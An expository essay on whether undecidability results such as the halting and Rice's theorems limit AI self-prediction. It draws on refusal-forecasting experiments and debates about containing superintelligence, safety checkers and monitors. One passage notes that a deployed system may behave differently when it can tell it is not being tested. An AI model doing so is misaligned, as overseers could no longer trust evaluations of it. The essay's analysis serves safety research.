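# Do undecidability theorems limit how well AI systems can predict their own behaviour?

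## What the theorems say and what self-prediction means

Self-prediction is a system's forecast of its own output, tendency or success. Refusal is a convenient way to test it in language models. The experimenter asks a model whether it would refuse a request, then sends the same request in a fresh conversation and compares the forecast with the response. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) ran this procedure on 300 requests, ranging from plainly safe to plainly harmful. Forecasts were right 95.7% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On requests that a model refuses only some of the time, accuracy was lower, at about 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

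Computability theory, the part of mathematics that studies which questions a program can answer, contains results that seem relevant to self-prediction. The best known is the halting theorem: no program can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. A language model and whatever produces its forecasts are both programs, but whether the theorem limits self-prediction depends on exactly what it rules out and which kind of self-prediction is meant.

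### Programs, inputs and halting

Mathematicians usually model a program as a Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. *Turing Machines and Understanding Computational Complexity* (Vitányi, 2012) describes the machine as a finite list of rules and a tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or a blank. The input is the string of 0s and 1s on the tape at the start. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under its reading head determine which rule applies. The rule writes a symbol or moves the head one cell, then sets a new state. If no rule matches, the machine halts. At most one rule applies at each step, so the machine and its input determine the entire run, which either ends after finitely many steps or goes on forever.

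One can also write the rules of any machine as a string of 0s and 1s, so one program can be the input to another. A universal machine takes the rules of a machine T, together with an input, and reproduces what T would do on that input. An ordinary computer is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory.

Running a program will confirm that it halts, if it does, but may never confirm that it doesn't, since a program still running after a billion steps could stop at the next one. An observer can tell that a machine will run forever if it returns to an earlier configuration of state, head and tape, because it will then repeat the same cycle. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the difficulty lies with programs that run forever without repeating. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is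 not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. It would halt if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A general method for deciding halting would therefore settle that conjecture, and many others, without any number theory.

### The halting theorem

Suppose someone offers a predictor, H. Given the text of any program and any input, H always finishes and returns one of two verdicts, "halts" or "runs forever". The proof builds from H a contrarian program, C, which takes the text of a program p as its input:

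1. C calls H to find out whether p halts when p's input is its own text.
2. If H returns "halts", C enters an endless loop.
3. If H returns "runs forever", C stops at once.

C is an ordinary program made of H, a test and a loop. Suppose C runs on its own text. If H returns "halts" for this run, step 2 sends C into the loop, so the verdict is false. If H returns "runs forever", step 3 stops C, so the verdict is false again. The proof assumes only that H always returns a verdict, so every such predictor, however sophisticated, gets at least one case like this wrong.

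Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, each entry records whether the row's program halts on the column's text. C reverses the entries on the diagonal, which record whether each program halts on its own text. The run of C on its own text is a diagonal input for H, a case in which the behaviour depends on the prediction and contradicts it. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single program gives the right answer in every case.

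Hamkins and Nenu found neither the word "halt" nor this proof in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks commonly attribute the theorem and its proof to it. Turing showed that two related problems are undecidable: whether a program goes on producing digits forever, and whether it ever prints a given symbol. The printing problem and the halting problem are easily translated into each other. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument for halting in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis named the problem in a 1958 book. The version with a routine a few lines long that does the opposite of what is predicted appears in a 1965 letter, "An impossible program", by the computer scientist Christopher Strachey, who had heard a proof from Turing but forgotten the details. Strachey claims only that nobody can write a program that will examine any other program and "tell, in every case" whether it terminates.

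### Rice's theorem

People who worry about an AI system usually want to know whether it will ever leak a password or whether it refuses a certain request, rather than whether it halts. Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to such questions in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). In modern terms, if a property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can determine, for every program, whether that program has the property. Rice stated this for sets of numbers that a program can list, but the content is the same.

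The theorem follows from the halting theorem. Suppose a program D could decide some such property. Assume that a program that never halts on any input lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite property instead), and choose a program B that has it. To find out whether a program p halts on input x, write a new program T that runs p on x, discards the result, and then does whatever B does. If p halts on x, T computes exactly what B computes, so it has the property. If p runs forever, T never halts on any input, so it lacks the property. Running D on T would therefore determine whether p halts on x. No program can do that for every p and x, so D cannot exist.

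This theorem applies to refusal. Some programs output a refusal when given request r and others don't, so no program can determine, for every program, whether that program refuses r. Gondil could still establish whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a request by sending it, because running a system is a good method when that system reliably finishes. The method doesn't work for programs in general, which may never finish. Rice allowed for such exceptions in 1953: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

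### The order of the quantifiers

The halting theorem has the form ∀H ∃(p, x), meaning that for every predictor H there is a program p and an input x that H gets wrong. Reversing the quantifiers gives the false claim that there is a single program and input that every predictor gets wrong. Any given program either halts or runs forever on a given input, so either a predictor that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "runs forever" is correct about that case. It is correct only by luck, but it still counts because the theorem concerns only whether the answer is correct.

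In *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, Valmari (2013) uses a patching argument to show that every predictor has infinitely many hard instances, and that no instance is hard for all predictors. A hard instance for a predictor is an input on which it fails. If we add a line to the predictor that returns the right answer for one of its hard instances, the patched predictor has one fewer. But the halting theorem applies to the patched predictor too, so it has another hard instance, and the patching can be repeated forever. We can also patch any finite number of cases at once. For every size limit, there is therefore a predictor that answers correctly up to that limit, because a finite table of the answers exists. Valmari adds that we need not know which table is the right one.

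An actual AI system accepts inputs of limited length, so such a table exists for it as well. Nobody could store it, since there are more than 10^143 strings of just 100 characters made up of lower-case letters and spaces. Still, because the table exists, undecidability alone cannot make a bounded system unpredictable. If the system is hard to predict, the reason has to involve time, memory or missing information.

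The theorem does apply to a single system in one case. Vitányi notes that the halting problem is undecidable even for one fixed universal machine, if the question covers all its inputs. An AI agent that can write and run arbitrary code, with unlimited memory and inputs of any length, would be such a machine. Undecidability here means that no single program answers correctly for every input, though for any one input some program does.

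The theorems guarantee that failures exist, but they don't establish how many programs of a given size are hard instances. Infinitely many hard instances can still be a tiny share of the total. For example, there are infinitely many square numbers, but only one in a thousand of the numbers up to a million is a square. The density of hard instances is a separate mathematical question, and the answer varies with the programming language. The theorems also don't establish how often hard instances turn up in use, or whether a particular system is hard to predict on the requests it receives.

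Computer scientists distinguish between worst-case and typical-case standards. A method meets the first only if it succeeds on every input, and the second if it succeeds on most inputs, weighted by how often they occur. Undecidability is a worst-case result. Gondil's 95.7% is a typical-case figure that depends on the mix of requests, and the same model would have scored lower on a set with more borderline cases. Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, argued in 2011 that the practical importance of unsolvability was unclear, since software tools could by then prove that many real programs terminate. His explanation was that most such programs terminate for simple reasons, because programmers almost never think of deep ones. This explains device drivers well, but it applies less easily to a language model, whose behaviour comes from training rather than a programmer's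 plan.

### Three kinds of imperfect predictor

No predictor is perfect, so it matters how a predictor fails. Valmari distinguishes three designs. An abstaining predictor (Valmari's "three-way tester") always finishes and is never wrong, but sometimes returns "I don't know". A "generic-case" predictor is also never wrong when it answers, but it runs forever on some inputs. An "approximating" predictor always returns yes or no, but some of its answers are wrong.

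Against the approximating predictor, the contrarian program C works exactly as in the proof above. Against a predictor that may never answer, C can wait forever at its first step for a verdict, and the predictor then fails to report that C runs forever. The abstaining predictor makes no error. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) work through this case in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, for an AI system that classifies programs and makes no false claims. Their program loops forever if the system classifies it as always terminating, and stops otherwise. Either definite verdict would be false, so the system abstains, and the program stops. Someone who trusts the system never to make a false claim can follow this reasoning and correctly conclude that the program terminates.

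Panigrahy and Sharan infer that no accurate and trusted system can reason at human level. But their definition of human level is severe: a system falls short if there is even one instance that it can never solve and a person provably can, and they built this instance around the system itself. For self-prediction, the more modest lesson is that a predictor can avoid all false answers only by sometimes withholding an answer.

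Abstaining predictors can differ widely in how often they abstain. One program always returns "I don't know". Valmari's example simulates a program of size n (counting its input) for up to 9^(9^n) steps, returns "yes" if the program stops, "no" if it repeats a configuration, and abstains otherwise. No computer could run this predictor, but every halting program on which it abstains takes more than 9^(9^n) steps to finish.

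An abstaining predictor converts easily into either of the others, by replacing "I don't know" with an endless loop or a fixed guess. The reverse is harder, because wrong answers aren't marked as wrong, and recognising that a predictor will never answer is itself a halting problem. Language models that forecast their own refusals are approximating predictors. Gondil also collected a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each forecast, which allows a rough form of abstention by keeping only the top-rated forecasts. This helps when the discarded forecasts are more likely to be wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it kept 85% of the forecasts, and 98.3% of those were right. It didn't help for Llama 3.1 405B, whose top-rated forecasts were right only 76.3% of the time.

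### Three tasks that go by the name of self-prediction

Experiments on "self-knowledge" in language models measure at least three different things, and the theorems bear on them differently.

Predicting an output means forecasting what the system will do on one given input, as in the refusal experiment. An early study, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), asked models about properties of their responses to hypothetical prompts. Models without special training declined to answer about half of these questions. Models can also predict whether they will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), they estimate their chance of solving a Python programming task before they attempt it, and on longer software tasks they revise the estimate as they work. Predicting an output is the task closest to the halting theorem because the forecast exists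 before the behaviour. The behaviour can therefore in principle depend on the forecast, which makes a diagonal input possible.

A second task is to predict a rate over many inputs, such as how often the model would give in when a user disputes a correct answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve model configurations to predict such rates across nine behavioural tests, then compared the predictions with measured rates. When a model had only a description of the situation, the correlation was +0.04, practically nothing. It rose to +0.24 when the model saw the exact test questions, and asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself gave a similar correlation of +0.28. These correlations are not on the same scale as Gondil's percentages, and success at one task does not imply success at the other. For example, we can predict how often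 a fair coin will land heads over many tosses, but not the result of each toss. Conversely, a model might predict individual refusals well when it sees the requests, yet be unable to predict how often it will refuse over a month of use.

Checking an answer already given is a different task again, because the model can inspect the answer it is judging. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence twice, once on seeing a problem and once with their own answer in front of them. It measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's error fell from 0.483 before answering to 0.286 afterwards, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0.341 to 0.472. On trivia questions, the timing made almost no difference. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale,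 2026), a broader comparison with nine datasets and five additional open models, found the later judgement better in nearly all settings, usually by a modest margin.

An answer that already exists cannot change in response to the verdict on it, so the contrarian program has no direct counterpart here. Undecidability can still arise from the question being answered. Anyone can check the claim that a program halts after 5,000 steps by running it for that long, but no general procedure can confirm every true claim that a program never halts. By Rice's theorem, it is also undecidable in general whether code written by a model meets a specification on every possible input, although a proof may be easy to find for a particular piece of code.

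## Arguments from undecidability to unpredictable AI

Several authors have drawn conclusions about AI from the halting theorem and related theorems. Each starts from a proof that no program can answer a certain question in every case, adds a premise about intelligent machines, and concludes that such machines are limited, unpredictable or unsafe. Most of the disagreement is about the added premise, as few people dispute the mathematics.

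### Turing's reply to an early objection

In a talk to the London Mathematical Society about a computer he was designing, Turing (1947), in *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, discussed an argument that the idea of an intelligent machine contradicts itself:

1. For some systems of logic, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable, so a machine built for this job must sometimes fail to answer.
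2. A mathematician who meets such a formula can search for new methods of proof, and ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula.
3. Mathematicians can therefore do something that no machine can.

Turing accepted the theorem but asked for "fair play" for the machine. It could sometimes give a wrong answer instead of giving none. Mathematicians also blunder when they try out new methods, and people give them another chance. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that "makes no pretence at infallibility". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Alan Turing*, he had similarly said a year earlier that a machine could probably play chess very well "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes".

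Turing's reply also applies to self-prediction, since the theorems are consistent with both a predictor that errs once in twenty forecasts and one that errs once in a billion. It doesn't show that a low error rate is achievable, though, and someone who wants a guarantee of safety may not accept even rare mistakes.

### Whether a program will harm people

The best-known argument about safety comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, which first circulated as a 2016 preprint. It concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the best human minds. To contain one, they imagine a function called Harm, which takes a program and its input and determines whether running the program would harm people. A second function blocks the run if the answer is yes. They argue that this scheme cannot work:

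1. Take any Turing machine T and input I, and write a program that runs T on I and then carries out some harmful action.
2. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. The program therefore causes harm if and only if T halts on I.
3. A Harm function that was right about every program would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such function exists.
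4. A superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and its input can include anything that such a machine can run.
5. No algorithm can therefore solve the containment problem for a superintelligence in every case.

Jaime Sevilla and John Burden replied a month after publication in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), written for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. They trace the core of the argument to Rice's theorem and accept that no procedure can check every program for safety. But engineers study particular programs, and some are easy to predict, for example one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

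Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point using calculators as an example, in an essay for a contest run by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. People have built reliable calculators even though no general method can determine whether any given program will behave like a calculator on every input. No such method exists because someone could write a program that behaves like a calculator only if a certain Turing machine halts.

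These examples answer the argument only in part, because a superintelligence would also be a particular program, and halting is undecidable even for a single universal machine. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI system not to execute arbitrary programs. Even a very capable system would mostly run routines that are likely to finish and to help with its current problem. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but we would hardly call people "unpredictable in principle" for that reason.

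Universality is also not enough to make harm undecidable. If a universal program only simulates Turing machines and prints the results, and has no connection to anything else, we can be certain that it will never transfer money out of a bank account. As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, the result of Alfonseca and colleagues does not apply to a system whose harmful behaviour doesn't depend on running arbitrary Turing machines on arbitrary input.

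An obedient AI agent could have this kind of dependence. Suppose users can ask it to run any program and, once the program stops, email a confidential customer list to a stranger. If the agent always complies and has unlimited time and memory, no algorithm can determine, for every such request, whether the email will go out. But the developer could make the agent refuse to send the list, so that the email would never go out. Alternatively, the developer could make the agent abandon any program after an hour. A checker could then predict whether the email will go out by running the program in isolation for an hour to see whether it stops.

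Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think the argument has consequences, because those who say a system is safe bear the burden of proof. They note that language models with external memory can simulate any Turing machine, and conclude that a strict demonstration of safety is possible only for systems that lack this ability. The isolated simulator is a counterexample to that conclusion. A more defensible version would require developers to show that dangerous actions don't depend on the outcome of arbitrary computations, which may be difficult to show for a trained model.

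Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could reduce the problem to "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They observe that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees that they are safe, and are still confident in them for all practical purposes, though the researchers doubt this confidence would extend to a superintelligence. Their theorem makes some error unavoidable only for a checker that must give a verdict on every program, so a checker for one well-designed system might make no errors. However, CSER cautions that a system that is predictable in principle may still be hard to predict in practice, and that complex programs with unintended consequences are a major potential source of risk.

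### Traits that depend on how a machine computes

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that we may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem covers only traits that depend entirely on which output a machine gives for each input. Other traits depend on how the machine computes, and some of these are easy to decide. For example, one can check whether a machine has exactly 50 internal states by counting them.

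Fox argues that many of the traits people care about depend partly on how a machine computes its outputs, not only on what those outputs are. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, its answers might have been just as good, but people would have thought it less intelligent. A machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer. Its outputs would match those of a machine that never handled the secret, but anyone watching its memory could learn the secret. An automated bus driver that always finds the right manoeuvre too late is not a moral driver. Fox conjectures that intelligence and morality both require a machine to work within some time limit. If so, Rice's theorem doesn't determine whether they are decidable.

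This removes one proof of undecidability but does not show that the traits are decidable, and Fox identifies some that remain undecidable. The objection is also weaker against the theorem about harm, which has its own proof. That proof works for any definition of harm, as long as running T is harmless in itself.

Time limits do make some questions decidable, however. In a million steps, a machine can read at most a million symbols of its input. A checker could therefore find out whether the machine always acts within a million steps by trying every input up to that length, although there are far too many to try in practice.

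### The self-prediction argument

The reply to Alfonseca and colleagues depends on the difference between all programs and a particular one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a second argument, which is meant to apply to any particular system that is intelligent enough. By deliberation they mean making up one's mind by weighing reasons for and against an action or belief. A safety-prediction algorithm is a relatively simple procedure that determines whether a system's behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes. The argument runs as follows:

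1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm existed for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of the deliberations that affect whether it acts safely.
3. No such algorithm can therefore exist.

They do not prove that self-prediction with certainty is impossible, but rely on the claim's intuitive plausibility. They argue that the result of a deliberation depends on the reasons, so one can be sure of the result only by weighing them. Until then, one may have overlooked something. They add that this is compatible with determinism. An observer who knew someone's brain state in enough detail might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but working this out from one's own brain states would take far more computation than simply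 choosing. The conclusion resembles that of the halting theorem, but it rests on the claim that deliberation has no shortcut rather than on a diagonal argument.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the system could use the algorithm on itself. They assume that the algorithm must be simpler than the system, and that an intelligent system can run anything sufficiently simpler than itself. They consider two ways to avoid the conclusion. Designers might prevent the system from running the algorithm or from reading its own source code, but nobody knows how to do this for a system that learns flexibly. Alternatively, the algorithm might be more complex than the system. It would then have to be unintelligent, because an intelligent algorithm would need a safety predictor of its own, and so on without end. They regard such a "stupid but complex" predictor as purely speculative.

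Even if we grant both assumptions, the argument has a gap, because an intelligent system may well be unable to predict all its deliberations but could still predict those that matter for safety. The argument would work only if the opening premise meant that a system can never be certain of anything about the result of a deliberation, which is false. A chess program may be unable to predict its next move before it searches, but the move is certain to be legal if the program considers only legal moves. Predicting safety requires this sort of knowledge, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that ensuring safety doesn't require predicting a system's every output.

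They also concede that the argument fails for probabilistic prediction. It would need the premise that no intelligent system can predict its deliberations even with high probability. They find this implausible because people regularly make such predictions. For example, someone can be fairly confident, without thinking about it in detail, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. If sound, the argument rules out provably safe AI but leaves open whether AI can be very probably safe.

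Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have two remaining worries about probabilistic prediction. The first is that, with so much at stake, a prediction should come with a provable margin of error, and they know of no reliable method for producing one for generally intelligent systems. Turing drew a similar distinction for ordinary calculations in the 1947 lecture, between proving a bound on the rounding error and repeating the calculation with different random roundings, which gives only statistical estimates that "leave much in doubt". The lack of a known method is a serious practical concern, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Random testing does give a provable margin of error for inputs drawn in the same way as the test cases, but a deployed system may receive different inputs, or may behave differently when it can tell that it isn't being tested.

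Their other worry comes from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, which they interpret as requiring anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances to have the same structure as that system. A controller for an advanced AI would then be about as complex as the AI, and its behaviour would need predicting just as much. This requirement seems too strong. A thermostat keeps a room within a degree or two of the right temperature without containing anything as complicated as the movement of the air. Similarly, a monitor that only has to block certain actions may not need to reproduce the reasoning behind them.

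### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Unlike the self-prediction argument, Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem has a full proof. It appeared in 2026 in the proceedings of FORC, a conference on responsible computing. According to the theorem, an AI system can have at most two of three properties: accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. People trust it if they assume it is accurate, with or without good grounds. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

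The simplest version of the proof uses the program described earlier, which does the opposite of the system's verdict. The full version also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to finish. It uses a program G, whose input is another program P together with a trace, meaning a step-by-step record of the system examining P:

1. G checks that the trace is a possible record of the system examining P. If it isn't, G stops.
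2. If the trace doesn't end with the verdict that P always terminates, G stops.
3. If it does end with that verdict, G runs P on the same input, P and the trace, and returns a different output from P's.

If the system is accurate, G always terminates, because it runs P only when the system has correctly certified that P terminates. Suppose the system certifies G, and call the trace of that verdict t. When G runs on the pair (G, t), step 3 requires it to return an output different from its own output on that pair, which is impossible. An accurate system therefore never certifies G. But anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can conclude that G always terminates.

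The result depends on its definitions. Without trust, a person can prove only that if the system is accurate, G terminates, and the theorem doesn't prevent the system from proving the same conditional statement. To prove that G terminates, the person has to assume that the system is accurate, and has no proof if that assumption is wrong. Accuracy has to be perfect, so the theorem doesn't apply to a system that makes one false claim in a billion. The definition of human-level reasoning is just as strict.

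People face similar problems. If someone must answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", either answer will be wrong, although an onlooker may be able to predict which one they will give. That wouldn't show that the onlooker is better at reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they don't aim to show that human reasoning is superior, and that their result concerns the worst case, so a system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They also suggest that problems involving calls to the system itself may become less far-fetched as systems become more general. Training a new system to recognise G only moves the problem to another program, as with patching a halting predictor.

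Panigrahy and Sharan prove several variants, including one about checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state. Another applies to questions with a time limit, which are decidable. For any limit of T steps, they construct a program that asks the system whether the current run will stop within T steps. The program stops at once if the system answers no, and otherwise runs forever. An early no would be false, because the program would then stop before the limit. An accurate system must therefore abstain unless it works for almost T steps, while a person who trusts it can see from a short proof that the program won't stop in time.

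A further variant, which requires a form of calibration instead of perfect accuracy, seems to conflict with the view that probabilistic prediction escapes these arguments. If the system answers "halts" with some probability, that probability must be within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. Panigrahy and Sharan show that for every such system that always finishes, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet the system always abstains on it.

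This requirement is much stricter than ordinary calibration because it applies to every program separately. Ordinary calibration only requires stated confidence to match accuracy across many forecasts, so individual forecasts can still be badly wrong. A system could be well calibrated in the ordinary sense on the cases it meets and still fail on the program in the proof, so the variant doesn't rule out reliable probabilistic self-prediction.

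### Is hallucination inevitable?

A similar dispute concerns hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements. Xu and colleagues (2024) use a diagonal argument to prove that hallucination is inevitable, while Suzuki and colleagues (2025) prove that its probability can be made negligible. Both results can be correct because they rest on different assumptions.

One diagonal argument about hallucination starts with a list of all the models of some kind and a list of all possible questions. We define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something neither of the first two models says, and so on. Every model is then wrong infinitely often. The tenth model, for example, is wrong on the tenth question and every later one. The argument depends on the assumptions that there are infinitely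 many questions, that a model must always answer, and that we may choose the "correct" answers after seeing what the models say. But real facts, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, don't change in response to a model's answer. A model could also avoid false statements entirely by always replying "I don't know", though it would then be useless.

Any claim that hallucination has a negligible probability assumes a probability distribution over questions. For any such distribution, a finite set of questions accounts for nearly all the probability. Suppose the questions are listed so that the first comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and each later one half as often as the one before. A model that answers only the first 20 correctly will be wrong less than once in a million questions on average, even though it would answer infinitely many other questions incorrectly. For realistic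 questions, the finite set could be enormous. A low rate of hallucination therefore also depends on enough good training data and a model that can learn from it, and the rate may rise if users ask different questions.

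## How many programs are hard to predict

Every predictor fails on some cases, but one that rarely fails may be good enough for most purposes. Whether undecidability rules out such a predictor depends on how we count the cases. If they are drawn from one fixed probability distribution, a short argument shows that undecidability doesn't rule it out. If we count the programs of a given size and let the size grow, the answer depends on the programming language.

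### One fixed distribution of inputs

Every input is a finite string, so we can arrange all possible inputs in a list. Their probabilities add up to 1, so for any error rate ε above zero, we can choose N large enough that the first N inputs have a total probability of at least 1 − ε. Each of these inputs has a correct answer, so there is a program that contains a table of all N answers. It looks up the answer when the input is in the table and guesses when it isn't, so it is wrong with probability at most ε.

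For a fixed distribution, undecidability alone does not set an error floor (a positive error rate that no predictor can beat). If every program-input pair has positive probability, the halting theorem implies that every predictor has an error rate above zero, but there is always another predictor with a lower rate.

The argument proves that the right table exists without showing how to find it, and the table may be enormous. In the hallucination example, 20 entries were enough only because the probabilities fell so quickly. If the probability of an input beyond the first N were instead 1/(1 + log₂(N + 1)), which falls very slowly as N grows, an error rate of 1% would require about 6 × 10^29 entries.

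The correct answers must also stay the same whichever predictor we use. A contrarian program with one particular predictor written into it behaves in a fixed way, so a table can contain the right answer for it. But if a system consults whatever predictor is currently installed, installing the table may change the system's behaviour and make the table wrong.

### Asymptotic density and generic-case complexity

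The lookup table works because any fixed distribution gives very long inputs little total probability. Programs have no natural distribution, and we can't give infinitely many programs equal probabilities, because the total would be zero or infinite. Mathematicians instead treat all strings of a given size as equally likely and study what happens as the size grows. A finite table then covers a shrinking share of the strings, so there may be a positive error rate that no predictor can get below.

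*Generic-case complexity, decision problems in group theory and random walks* (Kapovich, Myasnikov and colleagues, 2002) takes this approach. For a set S of strings, let ρ_n(S) be the share of strings of length at most n that belong to S. The asymptotic density of S is the limit of ρ_n(S) as n grows, if that limit exists. A set is generic if its density is 1 and negligible if its density is 0. A generic set is strongly generic if the share of strings outside it shrinks exponentially fast as n grows.

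An algorithm solves a problem generically if it never gives a wrong answer and finishes on a generic set of inputs. Like the "generic-case" predictors described earlier, it may run forever on other inputs. Generic-case complexity measures how much time such an algorithm needs on the generic set. Because time spent on the other inputs doesn't count, the measure applies even to undecidable problems. Average running time is not useful for these problems, because it is infinite if the algorithm runs forever on even one input that can occur.

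Many problems about groups are undecidable, or very slow to solve in the worst case, but group theorists had noticed in computer experiments that a quick check often settles most inputs. Kapovich and colleagues wanted to explain why.

An undecidable problem can be easy on most inputs for a trivial reason. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) gives the Post correspondence problem as an example. Its input is a set of dominoes, each with one word on its top half and another on its bottom half. The question is whether we can lay dominoes in a row, using each as often as we like, so that the top and bottom rows spell the same string. In any solution, one of the two words on the leftmost domino must begin with the other, so if no domino has this property, the answer is no. With 20 dominoes and random words of up to 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet, fewer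 than one set in 2,000 contains such a domino. This check therefore settles more than 99.9% of these inputs, but it doesn't help with the ones that make the problem undecidable.

### Machines that fall off the tape

In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2013, first published in a journal in 2006), Hamkins and Miasnikov prove that halting is also generically easy for one common kind of Turing machine. The machine's tape has a left end and extends forever to the right. A program has n ordinary states and a separate halting state. For each combination of an ordinary state and a symbol, 0 or 1, a rule sets the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. Each of the 2n rules has 4(n + 1) possible forms (n + 1 next states, two symbols and two directions), so there are (4(n + 1))^(2n) programs with n states.

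We can classify some of these programs without running them. If no rule leads to the halting state, the program never halts. Each rule then has only 4n possible forms, so the share of such programs is

(4n)^(2n) / (4(n + 1))^(2n) = (n/(n + 1))^(2n).

As n grows, (n/(n + 1))^n approaches 1/e, so this share approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%.

The full theorem covers almost all programs. The proof follows a random n-state program that starts at the left end of a blank tape:

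1. Each step leads to a randomly chosen state. For any fixed number of steps k, the chance that the machine halts or returns to an earlier state within k steps approaches zero as n grows.
2. As long as the machine keeps entering new states, it uses each rule for the first time, and that rule is equally likely to move the head left or right. The head therefore moves as if someone were tossing a fair coin to choose each direction, which mathematicians call a random walk.
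3. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk of this kind eventually returns to any given place with probability 1. A walk that starts at the left end of the tape will therefore fall off with probability 1.
4. Choose k large enough that the walk almost certainly falls off within k steps, and then n large enough that the machine almost certainly enters only new states during those steps. Almost every n-state program falls off the tape before it halts or repeats a state.

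The predictor runs the program until it halts, its head falls off the tape, or it repeats a state, which takes at most n steps. If a state repeats, the predictor abstains. Hamkins and Miasnikov count falling off as not halting, so the set of programs that halt has density zero. If we counted it as halting, the density would be 1 and the predictor would work just as well. They compare the hard instances to a black hole, because they occupy a very small region and the problem is easy outside it.

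The share of hard instances shrinks slowly, though. A random walk has about an 8% chance of staying on the tape for 100 steps. A program needs about 500,000 states before its chance of repeating a state within 100 steps falls to 1%. Adding these two chances shows only that the predictor settles at least 91% of programs of that size.

We also learn little from the theorem about programs that do anything useful. Gilman and colleagues point out that half of these programs fall off the tape on their first move. Almost every program also halts on only finitely many inputs when the input is a number written as a row of 1s, because the machine falls off before reading much of the row.

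The proof fails for a tape that is infinite in both directions, because the machine can't fall off. For such machines, Hamkins and Miasnikov could guarantee a way to decide halting only for the 13.5% of programs that have no rule leading to the halting state. They asked whether some method works for a majority of programs, or for almost all of them. *Generic case completeness* (Miasnikov and Ushakov, 2016) still listed the two-way case as open, and nobody appears to have settled it since for ordinary two-way machines.

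A small restriction on the programs reverses the result even for a one-way tape. Rybalov (2017), in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, numbered the states and excluded programs whose early rules mention high-numbered states. Every machine has an equivalent that obeys this restriction, so the restriction doesn't reduce what the machines can compute. But the early rules can mention fewer states, so early repeats no longer become negligible as programs grow. Rybalov proved that no algorithm solves the halting problem generically for these machines, with either kind of tape.

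### How the language changes the count

It is easy to invent a programming language in which hard instances are rare. Valmari describes SpaciousC++, which looks exactly like C++. A program runs as ordinary C++ if its first half consists of spaces, and otherwise halts immediately. Programmers can convert any C++ program by putting enough spaces in front of it. But nearly all long programs lack those spaces, so a predictor can check for them, correctly answer that programs without them halt, and abstain on the rest.

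Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result", meaning that a theorem holds for a reason that has little to do with what we wanted to know. Falling off the tape and syntax errors are other examples. A random string of characters is almost never a valid C++ program, so if we count invalid programs as not halting, almost every string is an easy instance. More generally, *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (2014) shows that if an algorithm gives answers on infinitely many inputs of some problem, we can rewrite the inputs so that it solves the problem generically.

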